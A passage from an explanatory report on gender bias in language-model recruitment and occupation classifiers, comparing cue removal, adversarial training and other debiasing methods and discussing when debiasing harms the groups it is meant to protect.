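Removing the explicit gender cues left implicit ones in place. With all nine models, a classifier could still identify a candidate's gender 75% to 80% of the time. Accuracy was highest with OpenAI's larger model, at 80.2%. But even simple averages of static word vectors allowed about 75% accuracy, so much of the remaining gender information must come from word choice and the structured fields rather than from subtle features of context.

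The next table averages the published results over the nine models. The last column is the ratio of the less represented gender to the other among the system's top 100 candidates, so 1 means equal numbers.

| Biographies and training | Best men found | Best women found | Gap | Ratio in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary | 93% | 40% | 54 points | 0.28 |
| Original, adversarial | 91% | 61% | 31 points | 0.55 |
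| Explicit cues removed, ordinary | 82% | 66% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Explicit cues removed, adversarial | 88% | 69% | 19 points | 0.76 |

Adversarial training narrowed the gap for all nine models on the original biographies, but removing the explicit cues narrowed it more on average. Compared with removing the cues alone, doing both narrowed the gap for five models and widened it for four. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training can supplement the removal of gendered words but should not replace it.

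The gap could widen even when results for women improved. When BERT was used with the explicit cues removed, adversarial training raised the number of top women found from 34 to 35 of 51, and the number of top men from 40 to 45 of 49. The gap grew from 15 to 23 points because the men gained more. With groups this small, one candidate changes a group's result by about two points, so minor differences between embedding models are not meaningful.

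The researchers chose settings for all the systems partly by how similar the scores of men and women were, so even the ordinary systems were tuned partly for fairness. They also allowed a larger loss of accuracy for original biographies than for edited ones. Real CVs contain more varied clues to gender than synthetic ones, so removing a fixed set of words may work less well in practice. None of the nine encoders had been debiased beforehand, so the results don't show whether that would have helped.

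### When debiasing harms the people it should help

A gap between groups can shrink because a system gets better for the disadvantaged group or because it gets worse for everyone. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, checked which of these happened on Bias-in-Bios. They tested swapped text, INLP, an adjustment meant to equalise true positive rates, and a method that trains separate classifiers for men and women, and averaged the results over five runs.

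| Method | RMS gap | Women recognised | Men recognised | Occupations where the gap grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.65 points | 80.58% | 78.70% | – |
| Equalising adjustment | 11.98 points | 73.35% | 71.41% | 39% |
| Separate classifiers | 15.61 points | 80.57% | 78.67% | 39% |
| Swapped text | 14.15 points | 80.56% | 78.51% | 39% |
| INLP | 12.11 points | 78.90% | 76.77% | 14% |

The two methods that reduced the gap most also made the classifier worse for both genders. The equalising adjustment lowered each group's score by about seven points, and INLP lowered each by about two. With INLP, the classifier recognised women less often in about half of the occupations. Swapped text had a much better trade-off, since it reduced the gap by 1.5 points and lowered the score by only 0.02 points for women and 0.19 for men. The paper counts even losses this small as harm, which makes its general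 conclusion sound stronger than the results for swapped text justify.

Zhu and colleagues propose that debiasing should substantially reduce the gap between groups and should not make the system worse for the protected group. A stricter version also rules out any loss for the other group. None of the four methods met both basic conditions in more than half of the occupations. The invented results below show how the conditions differ for a classifier that starts by recognising 90% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons.

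| Men recognised | Women recognised | Gap | Basic conditions | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 65% | 1 point | Fails, because women lose | Fails |
| 86% | 80% | 6 points | Meets | Fails, because men lose |
| 90% | 80% | 10 points | Meets | Meets |
| 98% | 75% | 23 points | Fails, because the gap grows | Fails |

The first result is the best if judged only by equal true positive rates, even though more surgeons of both genders go unrecognised. Equalised odds, which requires equal error rates of every kind, also permits equally poor results for both genders. Demographic parity requires equal rates of "surgeon" predictions, which a developer could achieve by labelling more women as surgeons whether or not they are.

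The definition of the protected group also matters. Zhu and colleagues define it as whichever group had the lower performance before debiasing. In their overall results that group is men, with 78.70% recognised compared with 80.58% of women. Within a single occupation it could be either gender. This definition has the advantage of following measured performance, but the resulting protected group can differ from the one that faces discrimination in society.

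Standard language tests may not reveal this kind of harm. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* compared debiased models on examples that contain female, male or stereotype words, which debiasing is most likely to affect. The usual benchmarks contain few such words, so they had consistently underestimated the loss of performance. Developers should therefore check accuracy separately on texts about each group.

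A rule against harming anyone can also preserve an unfair advantage. In the recruitment experiment, removing explicit gender cues raised the share of the best women that the system found from 40% to 66% and lowered the share of the best men from 93% to 82%. The stricter version of the rule would forbid this change, even though the original system had learned from scores biased in men's favour. A shortlist has a fixed number of places, so correcting a bias in favour of one group usually means that some of its members lose their places. Detecting toxic comments has no such limit, so one group can gain without the other losing, and the stricter rule is easier to justify.
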